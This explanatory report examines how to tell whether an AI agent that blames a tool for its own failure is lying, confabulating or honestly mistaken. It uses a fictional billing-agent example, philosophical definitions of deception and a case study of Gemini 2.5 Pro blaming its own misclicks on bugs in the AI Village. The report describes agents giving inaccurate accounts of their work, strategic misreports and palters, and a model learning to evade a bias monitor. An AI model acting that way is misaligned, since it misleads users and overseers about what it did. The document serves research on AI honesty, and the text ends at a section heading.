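# Lie, confabulation or honest mistake: classifying false blame by AI agents

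## How an AI agent comes to blame a tool that worked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by operating other software, such as by searching records, editing files, booking meetings or running programs. When a task fails, the same model usually writes the explanation that the user reads. Sometimes this explanation is false blame, meaning that it attributes a failure caused by the agent's own action to a tool or the environment.

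An agent that falsely blames a tool may have misidentified the cause and then consistently reported and acted on its wrong answer, which makes the blame an honest misdiagnosis. It may instead have produced a cause only to answer a question or fill a gap in its account, with no stable belief behind it, which makes the blame a confabulated excuse. In a strategic misreport, the agent represents the true cause but gives a false one because it misleads. "Belief" here means functional belief, which is what a model consistently asserts and acts on across contexts, whether or not it experiences anything. All three kinds of blame can reach the user as the same sentence, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of what happens between the request and the reply.

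### The loop and its records

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes agents as language models using tools in a loop. The model only produces text, so to act it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a piece of outside software and supplies the details it needs, such as a date or a file name. A program around the model runs the call and returns the result as text or an image. The result joins the context, which is everything the model receives as input when it next writes. The model then writes another call or an answer. *Slipstream* (2026), a study of long-running agents, describes the context as the agent's working state. He (2026), in the developer guide *Context engineering*, writes that tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages accumulate in it.

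The agent writes its report to the user by the same process, drawing on what is in its context at that moment and the general expectations about software it picked up in training. It has no separate view of what happened, so an error message that never entered the context, or has since left it, cannot inform the explanation unless the agent makes a new call to check.

An outsider can work from two records, the log and the chain of thought. The log is kept outside the model and lists the agent's calls and their results, so it is the stronger evidence of what the agent did. The chain of thought is the text a model writes as reasoning before its answer, and users often see only a summary of it. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model can write reasoning that omits what actually drove its answer.

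As a long job fills the context, agent systems use compaction. *Slipstream* describes a process in which the agent pauses, a language model summarizes the session so far, and the agent continues with the summary in place of the original context. Systems often do this well before they reach the limit, because models recall details less accurately as the context grows. Compaction doesn't change the log, but the agent may lose access to the details.

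### The March invoice

In this fictional and deliberately simple example, a user asks an agent for the March 2026 invoice total. The agent's billing tool takes a month in the form "2026-03", but the agent sends "03/2026". The call fails, and the agent tells the user that it could not get the total because the billing service is down.

The malformed date in the log gives grounds to suspect that the blame is false, but does not prove it, because the service might have been down as well. To settle the matter, an investigator can use a replay, which means running the recorded session again with only one thing changed, in this case the date. If the call with "2026-03" returns the total, the date looks like the cause.

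A successful replay with the corrected date doesn't rule out an outage during the first call, because the outage could have ended before the replay. The investigator should therefore also resend the original "03/2026". If the wrong date still fails and the right one works while the service is running, the wrong date is enough to make the call fail. But there could also have been an outage during the first call, so the investigator needs the billing service's own uptime record for that hour. If the record shows no outage, the agent's statement was false.

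Several research systems work on the same principle. *AgentCheck* (2026) reruns an agent against its real tools and holds every tool response constant except one, so a difference in behaviour can be traced to that response. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) is closer to the billing case. It puts one wrong argument into a tool call and compares the result with a clean run of the same task, though its wrong arguments pass the tool's format check and "03/2026" would not. *CARE* (2026), on customer-service agents, describes replays that vary the model, its instructions and the tool separately, and that keep a "multi-cause" or "unknown" label when no single cause is found.

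Models have so far been bad at picking out the faulty step by reading a transcript, though this would take less work than rerunning the session. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) cites a best accuracy of only about 14% at naming the right step on a benchmark called Who&When. A single rejected date should be much easier to trace than the average failure in such a benchmark, but the low accuracy is a reason to rerun the session and not just read the transcript.

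### Three histories behind one sentence

A replay can show that the blame is false, but not how the agent arrived at it. The same call, failure and message to the user can arise in at least three ways, and each needs a different fix.

In variant A, the tool returned only the words "request failed". Nothing indicated that the date was the problem, and services do go down, so the agent inferred an outage. It also behaved as if there were one. It waited a minute, sent the same call again, then suggested that the user try later. If that pattern holds up, this is an honest misdiagnosis, and the fix is a clearer error message.

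The rules of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, once allowed a similar problem. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025) describes a flight-booking tool that refuses departure dates in the past. The tool could return this refusal as a "protocol error", which the application around the model intercepted, so the model never read why its date had been refused. According to the proposal, the coding tool Cursor typically sent dates in 2024 and repeated the same request three times. The protocol's maintainers accepted a change that returns the refusal to the model as ordinary tool output, with the reason and the current date. The developer documentation page *Errors* (Model Context Protocol) now distinguishes errors the model reads from errors it never sees. The proposal relies on one example and reports no measurements, and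 its agents repeat a mistake without blaming anything. Still, an agent that can't read the reason for a refusal has little chance of learning that its own date was the problem.

Better messages may not prevent every case of this kind. *FaulT-Bench* (2026) tests agents on computer-network troubleshooting, and in some of its scenarios the user complains about a network that works correctly. Three agents still reported a fault in 11%, 16% and 24% of the runs they answered. Their traces show that they disproved the complaint, then kept probing until they found a real but harmless condition to present as the cause. The complaint had pushed these agents towards finding a fault. Nobody had pushed the billing agent that way, but a failed call may have a similar effect.

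In variant B, the tool returns a good error message that gives the required format for the month, "2026-03". The agent moves on to other parts of a long job, compaction runs, and the summary keeps only "March total not retrieved". An hour later the user asks why the total is missing, and the agent answers that the billing service was down. This answer is a confabulated excuse if it doesn't come from a stable belief about the cause.

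*KVMem* (2026), a paper on memory for long agent sessions, gives the general argument for why the agent cannot do better from the summary alone. Suppose that in history H₁ the tool rejected the date, and in history H₂ the service really was down. If compaction turns both into the same summary, so that C(H₁) = C(H₂), the model receives identical input and cannot tell from it which history occurred. The agent would be equally likely to answer "outage" in both cases, although that is true only in H₂. It could accurately reply that it no longer has the error message, and if it has access to the log, it could also check there.

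Ordinary engineering practice makes the loss likely. Anthropic warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details that turn out to matter later. An agent needs old tool results when a user asks why something failed, but in the same guide Anthropic recommends clearing them as one of the safest and lightest forms of compaction, because an agent deep into a job hardly needs to see a raw result again.

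The summary itself can also introduce the false claim of an outage. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 of them instruct the summarizer to include decisions or next steps as well as facts. They then examined 26,881 summary entries written by one such system, OpenClaw. Up to 17.9% had no source in any tool output or earlier summary; the share was 3.4% for exact identifiers and 67.7% for open to-do items. After compaction, the agent cannot tell an established fact from the summarizer's inference. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they analysed, the failing action carried out a specific summary entry. Of those 29 entries, 22 had no support in the tool outputs and 3 contradicted a tool output.

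Those were wrong actions in simulated apps, and extending the result to wrong explanations is an inference. But if the summarizer had written "billing service down", the agent would have read the outage as fact and might have repeated it and acted on it for the rest of the session. Variant B would then have been an honest misdiagnosis caused by the summarizer. In either case the fix is better records, above all keeping the error text where the agent can retrieve it. Min and Chen propose deleting summary entries that have no source, which could remove an invented outage but would not restore a lost message.

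In variant C, the agent has the full error text in its context and notes in its chain of thought that it sent "03/2026" where the tool needs "2026-03", but it still reports an outage. A clearer error message or a better log would not help, because the agent already had the correct cause. The note alone does not prove a strategic misreport, which also requires that the agent gave the false cause in order to mislead, and that motive needs separate tests. If those tests support it, the model's training has to change. Until it does, users have reason to trust the agent's accounts of its own work less, including the accounts they cannot check.

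Confusing the variants leads to the wrong fix. An operator who mistakes C for A rewrites an error message and leaves a misreporting agent in service, while the opposite mistake means retraining a model because it guessed at the cause of a bare "request failed". *CARE* makes the general point that a confirmed failure alone doesn't justify changing the model, and it uses replays partly to keep an automatic training loop from teaching the model to work around a broken tool.

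### Where a taxonomy of user complaints puts the billing agent

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied "agentic delegation failures", cases where an agent carries out a task in a way that departs from what the user expected. They gathered 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They drafted a list of categories from 120 posts that described failures, then used a language model to search larger samples for kinds they had missed. The final list has 23 categories in seven groups. A classifier built on GPT-5.1 applied these categories to the whole collection and found 6,623 failure instances in 4,367 posts. Compared with human annotations of 95 posts, its labels were mostly right (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of what the annotators found (recall 0.66).

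Misrepresentation, one of the seven groups, accounts for 17.3% of the instances. Its categories differ by what the agent misstates. The last column of the table adds invented statements by the billing agent for each category.

| Category | What the agent misstates | Share of instances | Billing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | what it did | 10.3% (679) | "I sent the month in the required format." |
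| Environment | what exists, or its state | 3.2% (213) | "The billing service is down." |
| Tooling | the tools or capabilities it has | 3.1% (204) | "I have no tool that can look up invoices." |
| Reference | what a source contains | 0.8% (52) | "The tool's manual gives the format as 03/2026." |

The outage claim belongs under environment, which covers any report of a thing's state that does not match its actual state. The definition's own example is the reverse case, in which an agent reports that a service is running when it is not. Variants A, B and C all fall into this category because the classification does not depend on what the agent believed or where the error came from. The category also includes errors other than false blame, such as an agent wrongly claiming that a file exists, so the 3.2% is not a rate of false blame even among these complaints.

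It is even less suitable as a rate for agents in general. Mittal and colleagues say they used Reddit for breadth, not to estimate prevalence, and their follow-up survey of 73 experienced users supports that caution. How often a category appeared on Reddit did not correlate with how many participants had met it (Spearman's ρ = 0.031). Participants also expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (ρ = −0.61). They rated misreports about the agent's own actions among the serious and hard-to-notice failures, and misreports about its tools as mild, at 1.83 on a five-point severity scale.

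The study's count can also miss false blame that users believe. The classifier's instructions exclude complaints about outages, connectivity and other platform faults, which is sensible for research on how agents behave. But a user who believed the billing agent would have posted, if at all, about an unreliable billing service, and that post would have been excluded.

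## What counts as a lie, a confabulation or an honest mistake

Unlike the Reddit taxonomy, definitions of lying compare a report with what the speaker believes, so they can distinguish an agent that never received a useful error message (variant A) from one that lost the message (B) and one that still had it and reported an outage anyway (C). The definitions differ on what else a lie requires, and they differ most on variant B, where the agent has no settled belief about the cause.

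### Belief and intention

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Mahon starts from what he calls the traditional definition, which is that to lie is to state to another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it is true.

A true statement can still be a lie. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, while believing that the comrade is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery, so the prisoner has lied by saying something true. Likewise, the agent in variant C would be lying even if the billing service had been down that hour.

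Variant A is not a lie on the traditional definition, because the agent believed the service was down and acted on that belief. Variant C is a lie if the note in the chain of thought reflects what the agent believed and the agent meant the user to believe there was an outage. This holds even if the agent had no opinion about whether the service was running. It gave the outage as the reason for the missing total, and if it believed the date was the reason, it believed its explanation was false. In variant B, the agent doesn't believe that the service was up or that the date was wrong, so it doesn't believe its statement is false, and the statement is not a lie on this definition.

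Many philosophers don't think a lie requires an intention to deceive. Thomas Carson gives the example of a student who cheated but tells a dean that he didn't. The student doesn't expect or want the dean to believe him, but knows the dean punishes only students who confess. Carson counts this as a lie because the student guarantees, or "warrants", the truth of something he believes to be false. On his definition, an investigator would have to establish only what the agent in variant C believed, not its motive.

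Carson also relaxes the requirement on belief, which changes the verdict on variant B. He allows that a false statement can be a lie if the speaker merely doesn't believe it. Roy Sorensen defines lying as asserting what one does not believe, and Seana Shiffrin holds that people lie when they assert something without qualification while agnostic about it. On all three views, the flat statement "the billing service was down" is a lie in variant B. "The billing service may have been down" would not be a lie, because the speaker doesn't guarantee that there was an outage.

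Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, adapted the traditional definition to language models. A model lies when it makes a statement S that differs from its belief B, with the intent of causing a receiver to believe S. They take B to be the model's answer when nothing presses it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. If T is the true cause of the failure, the variants come out as follows:

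- In variant A, S = B and B ≠ T. The agent is inaccurate but honest.
- In variant B, the agent's answers don't agree, so there is no B to compare with S. Ren and colleagues record such cases as "no belief" and do not count them as lies.
- In variant C, S ≠ B and B = T. The agent lies, if it also had the intent.

Ren and colleagues wrote the benchmark's scenarios to give the model a reason to deceive someone, and they treat intent as part of the scenario instead of checking for it in each case. Nobody gave the billing agent such a reason, so a mismatch between S and B wouldn't show whether it intended to deceive anyone.

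An agent's statement also has to be compared with what the agent believed when it made the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) show in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that a prompt can sometimes change what a model appears to believe, so a model that contradicts itself across two contexts is not necessarily lying. Compaction could have the same effect, so an agent that blames the date before compaction and an outage afterwards may have been sincere both times.

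### Deceiving on purpose and by habit

Unlike lying, deceiving requires that someone believe the falsehood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deceiving traditionally means intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If the user in variant C opens the log and dismisses the agent's story, the agent has lied without deceiving anyone.

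Here too, philosophers disagree about a speaker with no belief. In Bas van Fraassen's example, a man who has no belief about the condition of a bridge convinces a woman that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under a definition Carson offers, which requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, but not under the traditional definition. The agent in variant B is in much the same position, except that it is less clear that it was trying to convince anyone.

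*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Ward and colleagues, defines deception for AI systems. As *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports the definition, deception means intentionally communicating something false that the communicator does not believe to be true. That wording could also cover variant B, so the verdict depends on intention, which Ward and colleagues explain in causal terms. Roughly, an agent intends an effect if the effect is part of its reason for acting, so that it would have been willing to act differently if the effect were certain to happen anyway.

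If the user were going to believe in an outage whatever the agent wrote, an agent that reported one to create that belief would have no reason to prefer this report to any other, but an agent that writes "the service is down" after every failed call would still write it.

Smith and colleagues describe a similar contrast using a scale from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators passively, through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has led to playing in the garden, which is conditioned deception. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent thinks, which is tactical deception. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it is probably following a habit rather than a tactic.

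The agent in variant C could also be acting on a reflex. If training rewarded reports that blamed an outside cause more than reports that admitted the agent's own error, the agent could learn to report an outage after any failed call, even with the right cause in its notes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that raises the same problem. It was trained to summarize loan applications and rewarded for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not catch. The model may have planned the concealment or acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues expect a reflex because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

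If variant C is a habit of this kind, it would be a lie on Carson's definition but would fit none of the three kinds of false blame, so they don't cover every possible case. A strategic misreport requires that the agent gave the false cause because it misleads, and an honest misdiagnosis or a confabulated excuse requires that the agent didn't have the right cause. An investigator who can establish what the agent believed but not its motive should report the belief and say that the motive is not established.

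Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, use a definition that is easier to meet. They call deception strategic when it responds to rewards, incentives or instructions, meaning that the system can give true output but selectively gives misleading output when it has an incentive to. An agent that blamed tools only when this protected its ratings would qualify, even if it had no idea what users think. Smith and colleagues would still need to know whether the agent was acting on a view of the user's mind. Jones and Bergen also use "deception" on its own for any output that induces false beliefs, which they concede is broader than the ordinary meaning. This includes hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces without any strategy. All three variants are deception in this sense if the user believes the report.

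Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, define deception without reference to intention, because researchers have not settled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. They adapt a functional definition from the study of animal behaviour, in which deception occurs when a receiver takes a signal to mean X and acts accordingly, the sender benefits, and X is untrue. To count as deception, a language model's output must contradict a truth available to the model from its training data or context, and the falsehood must help the model carry out its instructions if someone believes it.

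In variant A the agent did not deceive, because the truth was not available to it. The truth was available in variant C. In variant B the error message was in the log but not in the context, so it was available only if the agent fetched it. If compaction had not run, the message would have been in the context, and the same thoughtless answer would have met the availability condition.

The condition about benefit is harder to apply. The user asked for an invoice total, and believing in an outage does not help anyone find it. On a strict reading of the definition, even variant C would not count as deception unless the agent also had an instruction that the false report helped it follow, such as keeping the customer satisfied. A looser reading would count escaping blame as a benefit, but an agent that sincerely blames a tool also escapes blame, so this benefit can't show which agent is deceiving.

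Taylor and Bergen could control whether a model stood to gain from misrepresenting its actions. They had 18 models play two-player games in which the model chose an action and sent the other player a message about it. They varied whether the players were competing, and in one version the other player had already moved, so the message could no longer influence that player's choice. Every model misrepresented its action in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when they could benefit from it. This comparison isn't possible with a single report from a billing agent.

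### True remarks that mislead

An agent can deceive without saying anything false. In all three variants it could have written, "The billing service returned an error." In variant A, the user would then know everything the agent knew. In variant C, the sentence would be true but would leave out that the error was about the agent's own date, so the user would probably blame the service.

Philosophers use "palter" for a true statement meant to mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she went out with Valentino the night before. On the traditional definition Mary does not lie, because she believes what she says, although she may well deceive her boyfriend. Some philosophers, however, count deliberately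 implying something false as a lie.

Definitions that require a false statement miss palters. Ren and colleagues deliberately measure only explicit falsehoods, and Taylor and Bergen look for output that contradicts the truth. *The Secret Agenda* uses a wider definition that includes failing to acknowledge information that someone has disclosed to the model. This definition would cover the selective remark in variant C. But it doesn't depend on what the model believes, so it would also cover an agent that had overlooked the message.

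A palter is not false blame in the strict sense either, because the agent never says that the tool caused the failure. If training punished only false statements about tools, agents could learn to leave out their own errors instead, and a count of false blame would show an improvement.

### Answers with no belief behind them

German neurologists began using the term "confabulation" in the early 1900s for the false memories of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a form of amnesia. Hirstein, in *Introduction*, describes a former office worker who says he spent yesterday doing the year-end inventory, although he retired twenty years ago. Such patients seem to believe what they say, and one researcher has called confabulation "honest lying". Hirstein considers defining confabulation as a false claim made without intent to deceive, but points out that this definition would include every ordinary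 mistake.

His own definition has six conditions. A person confabulates that p if:

1. she claims that p;
2. she believes that p;
3. her thought that p is ill-grounded;
4. she does not know that it is ill-grounded;
5. she should know that it is ill-grounded;
6. she is confident that p.

These conditions are based on a theory that two things go wrong, which Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, calls a knowledge error and a checking error. Langdon also notes that Hirstein's account extends to healthy adults who fabricate excuses. In variant B, compaction removes the error message, and the agent then fails to notice that its summary doesn't include a cause. The similarity is only structural, since Hirstein's theory of the clinical cases concerns brain damage.

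Hirstein's definition also does not require the claim to be false. A Korsakoff's patient who correctly says that today is Tuesday may still be confabulating if he got the day wrong the last four times. Likewise, if an agent has lost the error message and answers "outage", whether it is confabulating does not depend on whether there was an outage.

The definition's belief requirement fits variant B less well. Hirstein's patients are sincere, whereas a confabulated excuse, in this report's sense, has no stable belief behind it. If the agent answers "outage" and then consistently acts as though there had been one, its blame counts here as an honest misdiagnosis, though Hirstein might still call it confabulation. He attributes a looser definition of confabulation to Max Coltheart and Martha Turner, "providing an answer to an unanswerable question". This is closer to variant B, because the user's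 question can't be answered from the summary alone.

An answer that meets all six conditions may still not be a confabulation. According to *'Faultless' ignorance* (2009), existing definitions of this kind do not give sufficient conditions for confabulation. A review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction* describes his concept as a continual tendency to make ill-grounded claims, and one answer is not enough to establish such a tendency.

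Repeated answers are more informative than a single one. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* by asking which company developed the first commercial microprocessor, both plainly and after the user has professed loyalty to the chipmaker AMD. A model that answers "AMD" every time is hallucinating. One that names a different company each time is guessing. One that reliably answers the plain question correctly, with "Intel", but says "AMD" after the user professes loyalty is deceiving. Variants A, B and C roughly correspond to these patterns.

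Wu and colleagues test models on logic puzzles and use two scores. One measures how often a model gets a hard question wrong after correctly answering a simpler question on which it depends. The other measures a systematic bias towards one kind of answer. They say that neither score alone can establish deception, but treat high values on both as strong evidence of it. That inference seems too quick, because a model that loses track of hard problems and falls back on a favourite answer would also score high on both. A billing agent could do the same if it knows the right format when asked directly but, at the end of a long job, blames an outage because that is a common explanation for failed calls.

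Bortolotti points out that people do not confabulate intentionally. Someone who reports what they know to be untrue or ill-grounded is lying or deceiving. If the agent in variant B noted in its reasoning that it no longer had the error message and then reported an outage as fact, this would count against calling its answer a confabulation, even though it never knew the true cause.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes another kind of speaker, the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether a claim is true and hides this indifference. A liar, by contrast, has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it. The agent's answer in variant B could be bullshit or confabulation, and the wording would be the same either way.

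An investigator can test whether the cause was a missing record or indifference to the truth by giving the agent its error message back. If the missing record was the problem, the agent should now blame the date. If the agent is indifferent to the truth, it will keep choosing whatever sounds suitable, which will sometimes be correct. The argument that all text from a language model is bullshit, because the model only produces plausible words, doesn't help explain why this report was wrong, since it applies equally to the agent's correct reports.

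Variant A is an honest mistake because the agent had some evidence, a failed call, and drew a reasonable but wrong conclusion from it. Confabulation and bullshit are not honest mistakes in this sense. In variant B, nothing in the agent's context pointed to an outage, so the agent went wrong by answering at all.

### The log that the agent did not read

In variant B, the agent might have found the answer in the log with a single call. Not making the call was careless, but on the traditional definition, a person who says something false is not lying if they believe it, even for bad reasons.

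Hirstein's condition that the speaker should know better allows for a kind of negligence. By "should" he means that a properly functioning brain would have rejected the claim. An AI agent needs a different standard, such as an operator's instruction to check the log before naming a cause. Without such an instruction, the effort checking would have taken is a reasonable guide. An agent that could have settled the question with one tool call has less excuse than one that would have had to search a week of records.

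Carelessness can occur in variant A too. If the billing service had a status page and the agent ignored it, the misdiagnosis was careless, but it was still honest as long as the agent consistently treated the outage as real. So carelessness is best recorded separately from the kind of false blame. Shiffrin's objection to variant B differs from a charge of carelessness, because the agent could have qualified its assertion without opening the log.

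Deliberately avoiding the log would be more serious. Ordinary carelessness would not explain why an agent checks the log when another program fails but not when its own call is in question. An investigator would need many sessions to establish this pattern, and would still have to rule out a simpler cause, such as instructions that mention the log only in connection with other programs.

### Can a system without intentions lie?

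In *Would AI Lie to You?*, published in Communications of the ACM, James Hendler, a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, argues that AI systems cannot lie, because lying means intentionally saying something untrue to make someone believe it and AI systems have no intentions. When a model withholds information, he says, the people hiding it are those who built the system or gave it instructions.

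Researchers also disagree about whether language models can have beliefs. According to Jones and Bergen, some argue that the models learn only patterns in the form of language and lack the contact with its meaning that beliefs and intentions require. Others think the models' causal and historical links to the world are enough.

A definition like Carson's, which doesn't require an intention to deceive, only partly avoids Hendler's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common account on which a speaker makes a statement only if they intend the listener to recognize that the words have their standard meaning. Someone who denies that models have intentions can therefore deny that they make statements at all.

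The functional reply is that a system believes what it consistently says and acts on. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It will say so when asked, and it will also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France wants to drive to the capital. The billing agent would have a functional belief that the date was wrong if it corrected the date in its next call and blamed the date in a bug report. If it did both and still told the user that the service was down, it would be acting on one cause while reporting another. The operator would have to fix that discrepancy whether or not the agent's state was called a belief.

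Rejecting belief altogether also means that the agent in variant A cannot be sincerely mistaken and the agent in variant C cannot lie. All three variants become malfunctions, and we would still need other terms for the differences that determine how to fix them.

The functional reply is less convincing about intention. Consistent words and actions can show which cause the agent treats as true, but not why it gave the user a different one. Smith and colleagues point out that a model role-playing in a fictional scenario may only be following an instruction to act as a deceiver. If the operator had told the billing agent to speak for a company that never admits mistakes, the user would still have been misled, but Hendler would be right to look for the intention in the operator.

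Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) treats it as an open question whether today's most advanced models have the mental states that lying requires. It also describes a representation as something that must both encode information about a thing and help drive the system's behaviour. A trace of the rejected date inside the model would therefore show that the agent represented the true cause only if the trace also affected what the agent did.

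The functional reply therefore succeeds for belief, at least for classifying false blame, but Hendler's objection still has some force against claims about intention. A strategic misreport doesn't require a conscious wish to deceive. It requires intention only in the causal sense, meaning that the agent gave the false cause because of the effect on the user. Even causal intention may be impossible to establish in some cases. Smith and colleagues suspect that the beliefs and goals of current models may, at worst, be underdetermined, so that no fact settles which description is right.

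### The verdicts

The table applies the definitions to the original report of an outage. It assumes that a functional account of belief is correct and that the user believed the report. The second assumption matters only for deception.

| Definition | Variant A: the tool gave no reason | Variant B: the agent lost the reason | Variant C: the agent had the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying, traditional | No | No, because it did not believe the report false | Yes, if it meant the user to believe the report |
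| Lying, Carson | No | Yes, if it stated the outage as fact | Yes |
| Lying, Ren and colleagues | No, inaccurate but honest | No, because it had no belief | Yes, if it had the intent |
| Deception, Ward and colleagues | No | Only if it aimed to make the user believe in an outage | Only if it aimed to make the user believe in an outage |
| Deception, Taylor and Bergen | No, because the truth was not available | No, because the truth was outside the context | Only if the false report served its instructions |
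| Strategic deception, Jones and Bergen | No | Only if the answer responded to incentives | Only if the answer responded to incentives |
| Strategic deception, Smith and colleagues | No | Not without evidence of a tactic | Only if it was a tactic and not a habit |
| Confabulation, Hirstein | No, unless it should have known that its evidence was too weak | Close, but the belief is missing | No, because it did not believe the report |
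| Bullshit, Frankfurt | No | Yes, if it was indifferent to the truth | No, if it was hiding the truth |
| **Kind of false blame** | **Honest misdiagnosis** | **Confabulated excuse** | **Strategic misreport if it gave the false cause because it misleads; otherwise none of the three** |

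## Gemini in the AI Village: software bugs that were misclicks

The AI Village is a public experiment in which language models from several companies pursue open-ended goals, such as organizing an event or running an online shop. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, has run it on weekdays since April 2025. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* explains that each agent has its own Linux computer, internet access and a Google account, and that the agents share a group chat. Staff usually set a new goal each week and otherwise rarely intervene. The Village began with four agents and later grew to 27, according to Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

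Binksmith directs the Village. Kozobarich and Horwitz wrote *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* as unaffiliated observers who had watched the Village for many hours, and they call the essay far from rigorous or scientific. Claude models wrote the event summaries and agent profiles on the Village's website, which carry a warning that they may contain inaccuracies.

To click on something, an agent looks at a screenshot and replies with coordinates. The Village's server clicks at that point and sends back a new screenshot. If the coordinates miss the button, the server has still done what the agent asked, but the screen may not change, so a missed button can look just like a broken one. The agent is in much the same position as the billing agent in variant A, which received only the words "request failed".

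Every 40 actions, the system prompts the agent to write down what to remember, and the next session starts from those notes. When the notes grow too long, the agent shortens them. An explanation in the notes can shape how the agent interprets its failures for weeks.

### Two weeks of failed clicks

In June 2025, staff asked four agents to open online shops and compete for the highest profit. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, soon reported that the "Publish" button on the printing service Printful didn't respond and that the paint program XPaint opened whenever it tried to continue. It then reported that its terminal, browser and email had failed. On July 9 it published a plea for help online, saying it was stuck because of "a fundamentally broken environment" and not for lack of strategy or effort (quoted in Carrigan, 2026, *Why we need a machine sociology #5*).

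Gemini later wrote its own history of the contest in AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and staff added corrections. According to their notes, most of the bugs were Gemini's own misclicks or incorrectly filled fields, which it blamed on the system. The day after the plea, a staff member found that Gemini was misusing the tool that supplies the coordinates of items on the screen. Staff also noted that Gemini already had a shop up 13 days before the contest ended, so it had one when it declared itself trapped. It finished last, with a profit of $22 against the winner's $126.

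Gemini had some reason to suspect its computer. The editors concede that its terminal had a real problem at one point. AI Digest's *Holiday* recounts that Gemini's clicks stopped registering in the week before the contest, and that it restored them by turning off a graphics setting in Firefox. If that summary is right, Gemini had just found and fixed a real fault when the contest began.

Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, a staff review, that Gemini's memory then reinforced the suspicion. Gemini had recorded repeated errors in its notes during the contest, so it expected the next misclick to be a bug too. The Village had only one Gemini 2.5 Pro, and she leaves open whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit.

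Two Claude agents had opened shops while Gemini was still trying to log in to Printful, which was also evidence against a general fault. But Gemini could explain such differences. Kozobarich and Horwitz quote its complaint that its environment was "uniquely and quantifiably more hostile" than the other agents'.

Gemini also drew other agents into its investigations, once leading them through a week of debugging in which, Kozobarich and Horwitz report, they documented 26 bugs. AI Digest's *Form two teams and debate each other, while one agent judges* describes a similar episode that interrupted a debating tournament in September 2025. The director told the agents that almost all their earlier "bugs" had been misclicks or misunderstandings, and that they should have "a very strong prior on operator error". The agents still spent the last two days documenting bugs instead of debating. When Gemini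 failed to file its report on the state of the platform, it took the failure as further proof that the platform was unstable.

The agents could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they tested. Claude Opus 4.1 took this as strong support for the director's view, but the figure is hard to interpret because a real but intermittent fault may not reappear in a test, and an agent can "reproduce" a bug by making the same misclick twice.

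### What the mistakes cost Gemini

Gemini tried remedies that made sense only if the computer was at fault, whereas an agent that knew it had missed a button could have clicked again. It emailed the help desk, published its plea for help and, in the week before the contest, spent days examining Firefox's source code. That same week it posted its own password on Twitter, reasoning that this would prove to Google that it owned an account it was locked out of. These actions took time, and posting the password lost Gemini its Twitter account. Gemini also asked for help from staff, the people best able to discover that the blame was false, which an agent that was misreporting strategically would have reason to avoid.

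Gemini acted on the blame even though doing so put it at such a disadvantage, which is good evidence that it believed the software was at fault. The evidence would be weaker if the blame had given Gemini a way out of the work. An agent might have learned in training to stop difficult tasks once it has an acceptable reason. A bug report would supply that reason, so the agent would benefit from the false blame by getting to abandon the task.

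A chess tournament fits that suspicion better than the merchandise contest. On the tournament's last day, Gemini reported "game-breaking bugs" to the help desk, and staff told it to do its best with workarounds. Gemini accused them of not taking its report seriously and withdrew. Kozobarich and Horwitz describe it as bitter at first and later rather pleased with its decision. In the merchandise contest, Gemini kept working and put its T-shirt on sale five days before the end, so blaming bugs did not get it out of the task.

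Staff answered Gemini's email during the contest, but Gemini ignored the reply. An agent that only wanted an excuse might do this, but so might one that believed its email was broken, as Gemini said it did. Binksmith also notes that the Village's agents often don't read incoming email.

Gemini's record on other subjects supports the charitable reading. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a staff review from November 2025, Tekofsky named it the "Most Honest Village Agent So Far", but warned that it was unreliable about what counts as a bug. She found that the Claude agents had attempted about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, most of them containing errors or inventions, whereas Gemini wrote seven truthful ones.

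Gemini sent only seven emails. In one of the two campaigns that Tekofsky examined, most of the Claude agents were also accurate at first and became inaccurate only after five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped before it would have done the same. She found that Gemini overstated its successes too, though perhaps less than the other agents did. Still, Gemini did not use those emails to deceive people for its own advantage, as an agent inclined to do so could have.

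### Corrections and relapses

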